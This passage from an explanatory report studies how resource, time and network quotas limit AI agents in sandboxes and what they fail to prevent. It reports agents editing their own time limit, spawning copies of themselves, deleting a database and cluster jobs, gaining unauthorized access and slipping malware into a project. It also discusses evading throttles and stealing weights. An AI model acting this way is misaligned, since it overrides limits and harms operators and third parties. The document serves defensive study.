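If the kill also stops the framework, the agent loses its conversation and has to start again, perhaps with a completely different approach. Restarting is also slow, since starting the container and the framework took 31% to 48% of total time in these experiments.

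A cap set at the peak of 4,060 MB would let the whole run finish. Zheng and colleagues object that reserving that much memory for each agent would leave more than 90% of it unused. This limit also has no effect as a safety measure, because for nearly the whole run the agent could use 15 times its normal amount before reaching the cap. For the lightest task, the same cap would be 20 times the task's peak.

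A tight cap can even cause damage. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an out-of-memory kill can stop an agent in the middle of an action, which turns a resource problem into "an integrity problem", though it does not report a test of this. For example, a script that moves customer records between files might be killed after deleting some records from the first file but before writing them to the second, losing data that would have been safe without the cap.

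### Asking the agent what it needs

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, also called AgentCgroup, puts each command in its own control group inside the agent's control group. Before running a command, the agent can declare how much memory it expects to need, such as "high" for a test suite or "low" for reading a file. A small wrapper around the command line converts this estimate into a `memory.high` threshold, the soft limit at which the kernel starts to slow a process.

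When memory runs short, the system first slows low-priority work, then freezes it if that isn't enough. It kills a command only as a last resort, and then sends the agent a plain-language message with the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent might respond by running only the tests for the file it changed.

The researchers tested the controller by replaying recordings of three agents' memory use at 50 times the original speed. Together the three needed about 1,233 MB, but the machine allowed them only 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of them when the controller was off, but all three finished when it was on, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer.

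The test didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show whether agents can estimate their needs or would adapt sensibly to the message. An agent can also get the loosest threshold every time by declaring "high" for everything, so the operator still needs a hard cap around the whole sandbox.

The controller did badly in a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who were testing it against their own system, TenonAgent. On a machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory, they ran a batch of scientific data-analysis tasks:

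| Method | Time to finish the batch |
|---|---|
| AgentCgroup | 293.4 minutes |
| No control, with crashes and retries | 43.4 minutes |
| TenonAgent | 7.9 minutes |

AgentCgroup prevented the crashes but took almost seven times as long as running with no intervention. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to its 400 MB threshold for tasks classed as light. Any command that needed more spent most of its time waiting while the kernel tried to free memory. When they raised the threshold, the crashes came back.

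This is good evidence against a fixed, low soft limit, but letting agents adapt to a limit remains untested. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tasks into two classes in advance and replayed recorded commands, so no agent could declare its resource needs or switch to a lighter command.

### Waiting for memory

TenonAgent uses the type of command and the run so far to predict how much memory each command will need, and queues heavy commands until there is room for them. It also shuts down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them when the agent needs them again. In one test, the agents' peak memory use added up to 8.6 times the machine's memory, and every task still finished.

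These predictions work well enough for a queue, where mistakes can be corrected, but a hard cap set at the predicted amount would kill many ordinary commands. The best predictor missed about 17% of the commands that needed more than 1 GB, and its estimate of memory use was off by about 89% or more in one case in ten.

*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives another reason to delay a command rather than slow it. To the agent, a delay before a command looks like a slow reply from the model and does no harm, but a command that runs slowly can mislead it. For example, an agent trying to speed up a program might run a test that gets six processors instead of the ten it requested. The program would seem slow, so the agent may discard a real improvement.

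To measure this, Li and colleagues used recordings of agents on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up programs, and rescored the same finished programs on a crowded machine. The scores were 77% higher on average than on a machine with reserved resources, with very large swings in both directions. Under TideSand, which delays commands until enough processors are free, the average change was −4%. A tight processor quota could similarly spoil an agent's work without causing an error message.

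Systems like these weaken the economic case for tight caps. When Li and colleagues reserved each sandbox's full allowance, the machine used only 23% of its processor capacity on average and never more than a fifth of its memory. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour. An operator can therefore give every agent a high limit without buying enough memory for all of them to reach it at once. But sharing memory better doesn't reduce what any one agent can do, so a tight cap is worth having only if it makes the agent safer.

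### The same answer with less memory

How much memory a task needs also depends on how the agent writes its code. Wang and Shi (2026), in *SkillEffect*, took 24 data tasks, such as summarizing a spreadsheet or counting bases in DNA sequences. For each they compared an ordinary program, which loads the whole file into memory, with a lean one that reads only what it needs or works through the file in pieces. Both give the same answer. This is how many of the 24 tasks each kind of program completed under a hard cap:

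| Memory cap | Ordinary programs | Lean programs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | 0 | 12 |
| 128 MB | 0 | 24 |
| 256 MB | 4 | 24 |
| 512 MB | 20 | 24 |
| 1,024 MB | 20 | 24 |
| 2,048 MB | 24 | 24 |

In another example, a program had to find the 64 riskiest entries in a log of 750,000. Sorting the whole log took 772 MB. Reading it once and keeping only the 64 riskiest so far took 16 MB.

Caps this low are common. AWS Lambda gives a program 128 MB of memory by default, and *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, sets a 256 MB cap on the code its agents run. At 256 MB, only four of the ordinary programs finished.

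Agents don't reliably choose low-memory methods. In one test, an agent with no information about resources loaded the whole file in all 16 of its valid tool calls. Permanent instructions to save memory produced correct low-memory programs for nine of the 24 tasks, and telling the model about the limit after a failure did so for only four. Those tests used Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better. The low-memory programs in the table came from conversion rules that Wang and Shi wrote for each kind of task.

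### What happens to success as the cap tightens

The clearest test with a working agent is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks introduced in *Terminal-Bench* (2026). Each task has its own environment, tests, and recommended amount of memory and processing.

Anthropic noticed that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of crashes, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Its system guaranteed each container the recommended resources and killed it as soon as it used more, even briefly. The company that ran sandboxes for the official leaderboard allowed containers to go over for a short time.

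Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all. It gives figures for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the cap from the strict setting to three times the recommended amount cut errors by almost two-thirds but barely changed the success rate. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict cap would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a correct solution.

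Above three times, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the gain. With more room, the agent could also use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory cap, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under the same cap.

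A cap at three times the recommended amount lowers success by almost 4 points compared with no cap. Across the flat range below that cap, scores varied by just under 2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.40) but could also reflect a small real loss.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests repairs to existing software. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The success rate was only 1.54 points higher with five times the normal memory, probably because these tasks need less of it. The right cap therefore depends on the kind of work.

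### Eight hours per task

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits for version 4.0, which came out in August 2026 according to *Agentic Coding* by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project. They ran the tasks with far more resources than seemed necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. The old limits had been too tight, and some tasks in version 3.0 were failing because, in Snorkel AI's words, "the budget did not cover it".

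Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The leading models rarely or never reached it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A time limit that suits one model may therefore be too short for a less efficient one.

The average run in Zheng and colleagues' experiments took 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. A 30-minute limit would have seemed generous for those runs, but it would probably stop many Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks. Tasks have also grown in other ways, and those Li and colleagues recorded come with 2 to 16 processors and 4 to 16 GB of memory. Operators will have to measure resource use again as they give agents larger jobs.

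Some of what an agent uses is waste, though. In a set of challenges with no limits on time or resources, Terminal-Bench (2026) found that agents would run a full test suite, which can take more than 20 minutes, when a few targeted tests would have been enough. An agent without a cap has no reason to economize, so its measured use may be well above what the task needs.

### How to choose a cap

These experiments suggest a procedure for an operator who wants a hard quota but also wants the work done:

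1. Collect a sample of the agent's real tasks and run each several times, with so much room that none reaches a limit.
2. Record the peak use of each resource. Memory use can change by almost 3 GB within a second, so readings taken once a second may miss the top. The kernel keeps its own record of each group's peak memory, which avoids this.
3. Set a guaranteed floor at about the amount an ordinary task needs. The floor reserves resources so that other programs can't take them.
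4. Set a higher ceiling, at which the kernel stops the task. Only the ceiling is a hard quota. The gap between the floor and the ceiling is the *headroom*.
5. Run the tasks again under several ceilings, and choose the lowest one at which the loss of success is acceptable.
6. Write down the loss along with the ceiling, so that whoever tightens the cap later knows what it costs.

Suppose a machine has 64 GB of memory for sandboxes, and each sandbox has a floor of 1 GB and a ceiling of 3 GB. With 40 sandboxes, the floors reserve 40 GB and leave 24 GB to share. A sandbox at its ceiling uses 2 GB of the shared memory, so 12 can be at their ceiling at once. Most peaks last a second or two, so that will usually be enough, and a queue like TenonAgent's can handle the times when it isn't.

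For step 5, Anthropic suggests a ceiling at which scores don't differ measurably from scores at the floor. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that ceiling is three times the recommended amount. Anthropic's aim is to keep benchmark scores stable without making the benchmark easier. An operator who wants useful work should instead compare results under each ceiling with results under no cap, as Terminal-Bench did for version 4.0.

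Small drops in an agent's success rate are hard to detect. If an agent succeeds about half the time, an operator needs roughly 2,450 independent runs at each quota setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 4 percentage points. A company that tries 50 tasks at each setting will notice only a very large drop. It should probably set the quota above the lowest level that seems harmless in its tests, unless a lower quota brings a real gain in safety.

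### What the chosen cap prevents

For memory, that gain is small. Zheng and colleagues measured how much memory different kinds of commands added to the framework's 185 MB:

| Command | Added memory |
|---|---|
| Test suites | 518 MB at the 95th percentile with Haiku, 234 MB with GLM |
| Package installation | About 233 MB at the 95th percentile |
| Git | 13.5 MB on average |
| Exploring files | 4.5 MB on average |

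The researchers didn't measure deletion separately, but it should need no more memory than searching through files. A program that deletes a file only has to remove its entry from the file system and doesn't need to read the contents, so even a huge file takes very little memory to delete.

Now suppose the framework runs inside the sandbox and the operator lowers the cap step by step. Taking the Haiku figure for tests, a heavy test suite needs 703 MB in total, a heavy installation 418 MB, a Git command about 199 MB and a file command about 190 MB:

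| Cap on the sandbox | Heavy test suite | Heavy installation | Git | File commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 MB | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 512 MB | Killed | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 256 MB | Killed | Killed | Runs | Runs |
| 192 MB | Killed | Killed | Killed | Runs |

To stop the file commands, the operator would have to set the memory cap below 190 MB, where the framework itself barely fits. The cap fails the separation condition because deleting a project takes less memory than testing it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the figures for tests and installations are for the heaviest commands, while the others are averages. But even GLM's tests needed about 50 times as much memory as a file command.

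Tightening the cap might even make the agent more dangerous. At 512 MB, it can still edit and delete code but may not be able to run the tests that would reveal a mistake.

A memory cap does little to limit the number of copies of the agent. If the model runs on a provider's servers, each copy needs only the 185 MB that the agent framework uses, so a 4 GB sandbox has room for about 22 idle copies. The operator would need to cap model calls to limit what the copies do.

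A time limit has the same weakness. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Terminal-Bench allows eight hours, which is 3,200 times as long, but even a limit just long enough for a ten-minute repair would not have prevented the deletion.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trains its agents in millions of sandboxes a day. One agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the log of its output grew to tens of gigabytes. A disk quota that covered the log would have stopped this without affecting normal work. Another agent used `grep`, an ordinary search command, to search every file on the system, including a special file that exposes part of the kernel's memory records. Reading that file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. No reasonable quota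 would have prevented the crash, because the search didn't use an unusual amount of any resource.

A quota on processor time can be tighter before real work fails, if it limits the total used. The agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used an average of 13.2% of one processor with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. With either model, an average run used less than a minute of processor time. DeepSeek sees the same pattern on a much larger scale, with about 90% of its sandboxes using no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

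An operator could therefore allow ten processor-minutes per task, more than ten times the average. A hidden program that mines cryptocurrency on four processors would use that up in two and a half minutes. Under the eight-hour time limit alone, it could use 32 processor-hours, or 192 times as much. The kernel cannot limit a control group's total processor time, but it does record it, so a monitoring program outside the sandbox could check the total every few seconds and kill the group if it exceeds the limit.

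Some legitimate tasks, such as compiling a large program, need far more than ten minutes, so the operator would have to measure them and set a larger allowance. Capping the agents at their average speed, 13% of a processor, would be a mistake here too. Their use sometimes rose above 175%, and under that cap a test suite that needs one processor for a minute would take almost eight minutes.

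## What can limits on network traffic prevent?

Network limits are more promising than memory caps because some of the worst things an agent could do require far more network traffic than ordinary work does. A program that spreads from machine to machine has to contact a great many of them, and stealing a large AI model requires transferring a very large file.

The spreading program may send each machine only a few hundred bytes, so a limit on bytes does little to stop it. The thief may send a trillion bytes to a single address, which a limit on new contacts does nothing to prevent.

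### The virus throttle

Matthew Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting a computer's connections to new machines. Antivirus programs of the time recognized a virus by its code, so they were useless against a new one until somebody had studied it. Williamson's limit relied on behaviour instead. An infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it contacted recently.

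Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version for Linux. It intercepts the packet that opens each outgoing connection and follows these rules:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses. A connection to an address on the list goes ahead at once. So does a connection to a new address if the list has a free place, which the new address then takes.
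2. Any other request joins a *delay queue*.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, plus any others to the same destination. That address joins the list and the oldest one drops off. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the oldest address drops off anyway, which frees a place.
4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

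The throttle lets a computer exchange any amount of data with the machines on its list but add only about one new machine a second. It delays requests before it blocks anything, so a harmless program that briefly exceeds the limit runs only a little slower.

The settings come from measurements of ordinary traffic. *Virus Throttling* (Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, 2003) found that a list of five recent contacts and a limit of one new contact a second suited web browsing. Email needed a longer list, about 20 addresses, but could be limited to one new address every ten minutes. The Windows services for naming computers and sharing files were hard to throttle because they contact many machines in bursts.

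Three people then worked behind a throttle for two months. Almost 98% of their roughly 82,400 connections went through without delay. The users didn't notice any of the delays, the longest of which was five seconds and occurred once.

How quickly the throttle stops a worm (a program that spreads by itself) follows from the rules. If the worm tries r new machines a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 a second. It reaches 100 after about

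100 / (r − 1) seconds

The experiments came close to this for slower worms:

| New contacts attempted per second | Predicted time to block | Measured time | Connections allowed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |
| 850 (the Slammer worm) | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The fastest worms filled the queue even sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because they send their requests in bursts.

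A throttle protects other machines, not the one it runs on, so its effect on an outbreak depends on how many machines have one. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda, a real worm, on an isolated network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all of them in about 20 minutes. Throttling half of the computers barely slowed it, because each unthrottled one could keep infecting the rest. When three quarters had throttles, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same time, and when all of them had throttles, it didn't spread at all. An operator who runs agents can get the same result among their own sandboxes by throttling all of them.

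### Slammer

In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available for six months (Ször and Perriot, *Slamdunk*, 2003). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

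The Slammer worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. Earlier worms had to wait for a reply from each machine before sending themselves over, but Slammer sent its packet to random addresses in an endless loop, so only the speed of the infected machine's internet connection limited it. Early in the worm's spread, infected machines sent about 4,000 packets a second on average, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000.

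Connection speed limits bytes per second, so Slammer was in effect a test of that kind of limit. At 10 megabits per second, the sandbox from the first worked example could send about 3,100 copies of Slammer a second, each to a different machine. A limit of one new contact a second would cut that rate about 3,000-fold.

The difference greatly affects how fast such a worm can grow. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and 75,000 of them, or roughly one in 57,000, belonged to vulnerable computers. At 3,100 packets a second, an infected machine would find one about every 19 seconds. At one packet a second, it would take about 16 hours, and in practice the throttle's queue would fill and the throttle would cut the machine off within the first second.

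A limit on bytes would have to be as low as 404 bytes a second to produce the same slowdown, and a one-megabyte photo would then take 41 minutes to upload. A daily limit of 1 GB wouldn't help much either, because it would still allow almost 2.5 million copies of the worm, enough to infect about 43 machines.

Limiting how many bytes each machine can send helps prevent congestion. The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic congested networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and some cash machines stopped working. Moore and colleagues recommend that critical networks prevent a few machines from using all the capacity. If a site with a gigabit connection limits each machine to 10 megabits per second, one infected machine can use only 1% of the site's capacity.

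A limit on contacts works only if it counts the kind of contact a program makes. The throttle for ordinary connections detects the packet that opens a connection, so it would miss Slammer, which used UDP, a protocol that lets a program send data without opening a connection first. To stop Slammer, Twycross and Williamson needed a second version that treats every UDP packet as a separate contact.

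### Slow worms and busy programs

A worm that contacts one new machine a second never fills the queue, so it can reach 86,400 machines a day without triggering anything. Williamson, Twycross and colleagues accepted this because other defences can deal with slow threats, and the throttle at least gives people time to use them. That argument is weaker for an agent that nobody is watching. An AI agent might also work out the limit and stay below it, which a 404-byte worm could not do. A daily cap of 500 new addresses would help, because it would stop the slow worm in less than nine minutes.

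Throttling can also hinder legitimate programs that contact many machines quickly, such as web crawlers, network scanners and the servers that look up internet addresses. The HP researchers conceded that machines running these programs would be difficult to throttle. The agent that tried to index DN42 had the task of scanning the network, so a throttle tight enough to block a worm would have blocked the task too.

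Most agents fall somewhere in between. A coding agent that downloads packages and pushes its work to one server probably needs only a few addresses. An agent doing research on the web behaves more like a crawler. If it opens 30 websites at once, each at one address, five go through immediately and the other 25 wait, the last of them for about 25 seconds. If it opens 200, the queue passes 100 and the throttle cuts it off. In practice, waits would be longer and the cutoff would come sooner, because a single web page today can load material from dozens of addresses and the throttle counts a repeated attempt as another request. The original settings are based on measurements more than 20 years old, so an operator would have to take new ones.

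Williamson and Parry, in *Virus throttling for instant messaging*, state that throttling works well if a spreading virus produces traffic significantly different from normal traffic. This is the separation condition, with new contacts as the limited resource.

It also matters where the throttle counts destinations. Many companies send all web traffic through a *proxy*, a server that fetches pages on behalf of other machines. A throttle on the sandbox then registers only one destination, however many sites the agent visits, so the operator has to put the throttle on the proxy. An agent could hide its destinations in the same way by routing its traffic through a relay elsewhere on the internet. And if the throttle runs on the agent's own machine, the agent may be able to switch it off, as some viruses of the time did with firewalls. Williamson, Twycross and colleagues suggested moving the throttle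 into the network for that reason.

### Keeping a model's weights inside

To steal an AI model, a thief needs its *weights*, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. The thief can then run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. A model could also steal its own weights, and in its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists a model copying itself out and operating on its own as one possible path to serious harm.

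A limit on new contacts does not stop the theft of model weights, because the thief needs only one destination. But weights are very large, so a limit on bytes sent can work. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes just over nine days, which gives the developer a much better chance of noticing.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of protections that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls and says that most are also used by other careful companies, while the limits on outbound data are more specific to protecting model weights. It hopes to eventually set the limits so low that a thief, even one who has broken deep into its systems, is very unlikely to finish copying the weights before someone detects the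 theft.

That was a goal, and Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and experimental. An earlier benefit was that its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems before they could set any limit, which also made detection easier. The February 2026 report still claims only that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the speed limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Both exclude nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 should withstand.

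The limits were still among ten listed controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

A developer can't set the limit very low, because customers need the model's answers. If each token takes about four bytes, a terabyte is 250 billion tokens, which a data centre serving 10 million tokens a second sends in about seven hours. A limit that allows this traffic also allows a thief to send out a terabyte of weights in the same time, if the thief can replace the answers with weights. Customers would quickly notice the missing answers. A patient thief would use only the spare capacity, so the gap between the limit and normal traffic matters more than the limit. With one spare megabit per second, sending a terabyte takes 93 days.

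*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to lower the limit without cutting off customers. Text compresses very well, generally further than weights do. If the data centre in this example could compress its answers to a tenth of their size before sending them, the developer could make the limit ten times lower, and stealing the weights would take almost three days. The paper also proposes that the most capable models only answer short questions from a weaker model outside, within a strict limit on the number of bits, and that the weaker model writes the full text. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends similar ways to send less data, such as removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the protected area. It calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the limit holds even if every attempt at detection fails.

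A thief can also compress the weights to send them faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) is probably feasible if the thief retrains the model afterwards to repair the damage. Compressing a trillion-parameter model from eight bits per parameter to one shrinks it from a terabyte to 125 GB, and cuts the time needed to send it at 10 megabits per second from nine days to 28 hours. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model.

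According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a bandwidth limit works only if it applies to all outbound connections from every place where the weights are stored. Ten connections limited to 10 megabits per second each can together send a terabyte in 22 hours. One forgotten backup server with a gigabit connection can send the same amount in two hours. Network limits also don't prevent someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

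A developer could also keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to learn how much productivity its staff would lose. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now says that the company plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Harm that fits in a few bytes

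Model weights are exceptional in being both valuable and enormous. Most things worth stealing are much smaller. These are the times to send some of them at 10 megabits per second:

| What leaves | Approximate size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 TB | 9.3 days |
| The same weights, heavily compressed | 125 GB | 28 hours |
| A million credit card numbers | 16 MB | 13 seconds |
| One copy of Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.3 milliseconds |
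| A password or access key | 100 bytes | 0.08 milliseconds |

The operator would have to limit traffic to about 0.01 bits per second for the 100-byte key to take a full day to send. At that speed, an ordinary email of a few kilobytes would take more than a month.

An attacker with a stolen access key may also be able to use a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. No weights left Anthropic's systems, so a limit on moving terabytes made no difference.

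Harmful messages can also stay within a network limit. The email throttle allows one new address every ten minutes, which would make bulk spam impractical. But an agent that sends a false announcement to a company's mailing list contacts only one address, and the mail server delivers it to all 50,000 customers. An agent that emails a confidential document to the wrong person also contacts only one address.

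Some destructive requests never leave the internal network, so a limit on outbound traffic wouldn't apply to them. Ai.rud.is describes how an agent working inside Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. To prevent the deletion, a limit on internal traffic would have to be low enough to block one short command.

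Blocking all network traffic would prevent much of the harm an agent could do outside its own environment, if the block actually works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models could reach the internet only because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

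In another case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets. In the most serious run, according to ai.rud.is, the agent picked the wrong open-source project as its target and submitted a genuine bug fix that concealed a program for installing malware. It then used a second account to make the change look approved.

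This takes a few accounts, a few kilobytes of code and contact with a handful of machines. It would stay under the 1 GB daily quota and probably under the throttle too. If the project had accepted the change, its users would have downloaded the malware over connections that limits on the agent don't cover.

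## How do agents behave when they reach a limit?

A quota usually stops a command and leaves the agent running. The kernel kills a test suite or refuses to write a file, the agent framework passes on the error message, and the model decides what to try next. How much harm the quota prevents depends partly on that decision. Suppose an agent is converting a user's video files when the disk reaches its hard limit. It could respond in at least six ways:

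| Response | What the agent might do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Economise | Convert one file at a time and clear its own temporary files | Finishes the task, usually without harm |
| Stop and report | Tell the user how far it got | Harmless, but leaves the task unfinished |
| Retry | Run the same conversion again | Wastes processing until something else stops it |
| Ask for more | Request another 20 GB | Safe if a person decides |
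| Make room | Delete some files | Depends on whose files they are |
| Change the limit | Edit the setting that holds it | Removes the protection |

The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls was an expensive example of retrying. Even economising can do harm when the careful method uses more of the limited resource. For example, the tractors hit more animals when swerving took more fuel.

### The AI Scientist

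The best-known case of an agent trying to change its limit dates from 2024. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had built a system called the AI Scientist with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system proposed machine learning ideas, edited a program to test each one, ran it and wrote a paper about the results. Each paper cost about $15.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, adds that the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

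Two other incidents did not involve reaching a limit. In one run, the system saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model it was training) after every update, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. In another, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. The 10 GB disk quota from the first worked example would have stopped the checkpoints at about 1% of the space they took, and an ordinary cap on processes would have stopped the copies.

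*The AI Scientist* treats the edited time limit as an attempt to bypass the researchers' constraints, with possible implications for AI safety. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the system in some depth, found the edit unsurprising. The system wrote its code through Aider, a tool that shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, and Koppel asks what else anyone would expect when the error is a timeout (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*).

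The code that Sakana AI released supports Koppel's reading. Its instructions don't mention the time limit, let alone forbid changing it. The edited line also seems to have belonged to the experiment script, which the system had the job of editing. (The released version is not quite the one that produced the incident, so some doubt remains.)

The episode is therefore weak evidence that agents resist limits, but good evidence that limits should be kept out of files that the agent edits. An agent can remove a limit from such a file without any wish to escape it. If a separate program had enforced the two-hour limit, it would have ended the experiment on time whatever the script contained.

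*The AI Scientist* reports that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". It recommends running such systems in containers, with restricted internet access and limits on storage.

### What later research agents adopted

Several later systems enforce their limits from outside. *CodeScientist* (2025), another system that runs its own experiments, allows 90 minutes for each attempt to get an experiment working and six hours for all attempts together. The six-hour limit caps the total time, which in AutoResearchClaw can grow with every retry.

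*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs psychology experiments with human participants. The system chooses its own time limits up to a hard ceiling, and its storage also has hard limits.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lets the agent adjust one of its limits, the time allowed for a shell command. A command stops after 120 seconds by default, but the agent may set a longer time if the command needs it. The run also has separate limits on total time and total spending on model calls, and it ends when either is used up. The agent can check both totals but can't extend them. Under these rules, the AI Scientist would have been allowed to give a slow experiment more time, and doing so would not have affected the overall limit.

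### Do agents know how much more they need?

An agent has to know roughly how much more its task will take in order to economise or stop in good time. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, software repairs, and running a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

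They first let each model work without a budget and recorded what every step used. Then they replayed each recording up to a given step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. On software repairs, these were the results:

| Model | Tasks solved | True remaining cost fell within the model's range |
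|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer tasks than three of the other models but made the best forecasts. Across all tasks, skill at solving them correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting, at about 0.35.

On every kind of task, each model underestimated how much more of the budget it would need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still mostly rated the task as feasible after using 60% of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run.

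An agent that underestimates its needs may start a job that its budget can't cover, and a hard cap could stop it halfway, like the script killed while moving customer records. An operator could reduce this risk by setting a soft limit at, say, 80% of the budget. When usage reaches that limit, the framework prompts the agent to start nothing new and leave its work in order. The operator's meter has to trigger this warning, because a warning based on the agent's own estimate would often come too late.

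The estimates can still save money. When Lin and colleagues ended runs as soon as the model declared the task impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. After training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, distinguished feasible tasks from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. But even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the true cost at most 47% of the time.

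All of these tests measure forecasts on recorded runs, so they don't show what the models would do at a real cap. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may forecast better.

Another approach is to keep the agent informed of its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that reports, before every step, how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has the agent predict whether its next calls are likely to serve its purpose, and plans its use of the budget around that prediction. Giving an agent the goal of saving resources isn't enough. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the AI Scientist for research on saving energy, it ran one experiment that used more computing than before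 and reported better accuracy instead.

### Stopping early and running out early

Agents that can see a real budget still manage it badly, at least on long projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had 120 hours for each question. It could check its remaining time, tokens and compute whenever it liked, and its log shows that it often did. Yet it used only about a third of its token budget on one question and 40% on the other.

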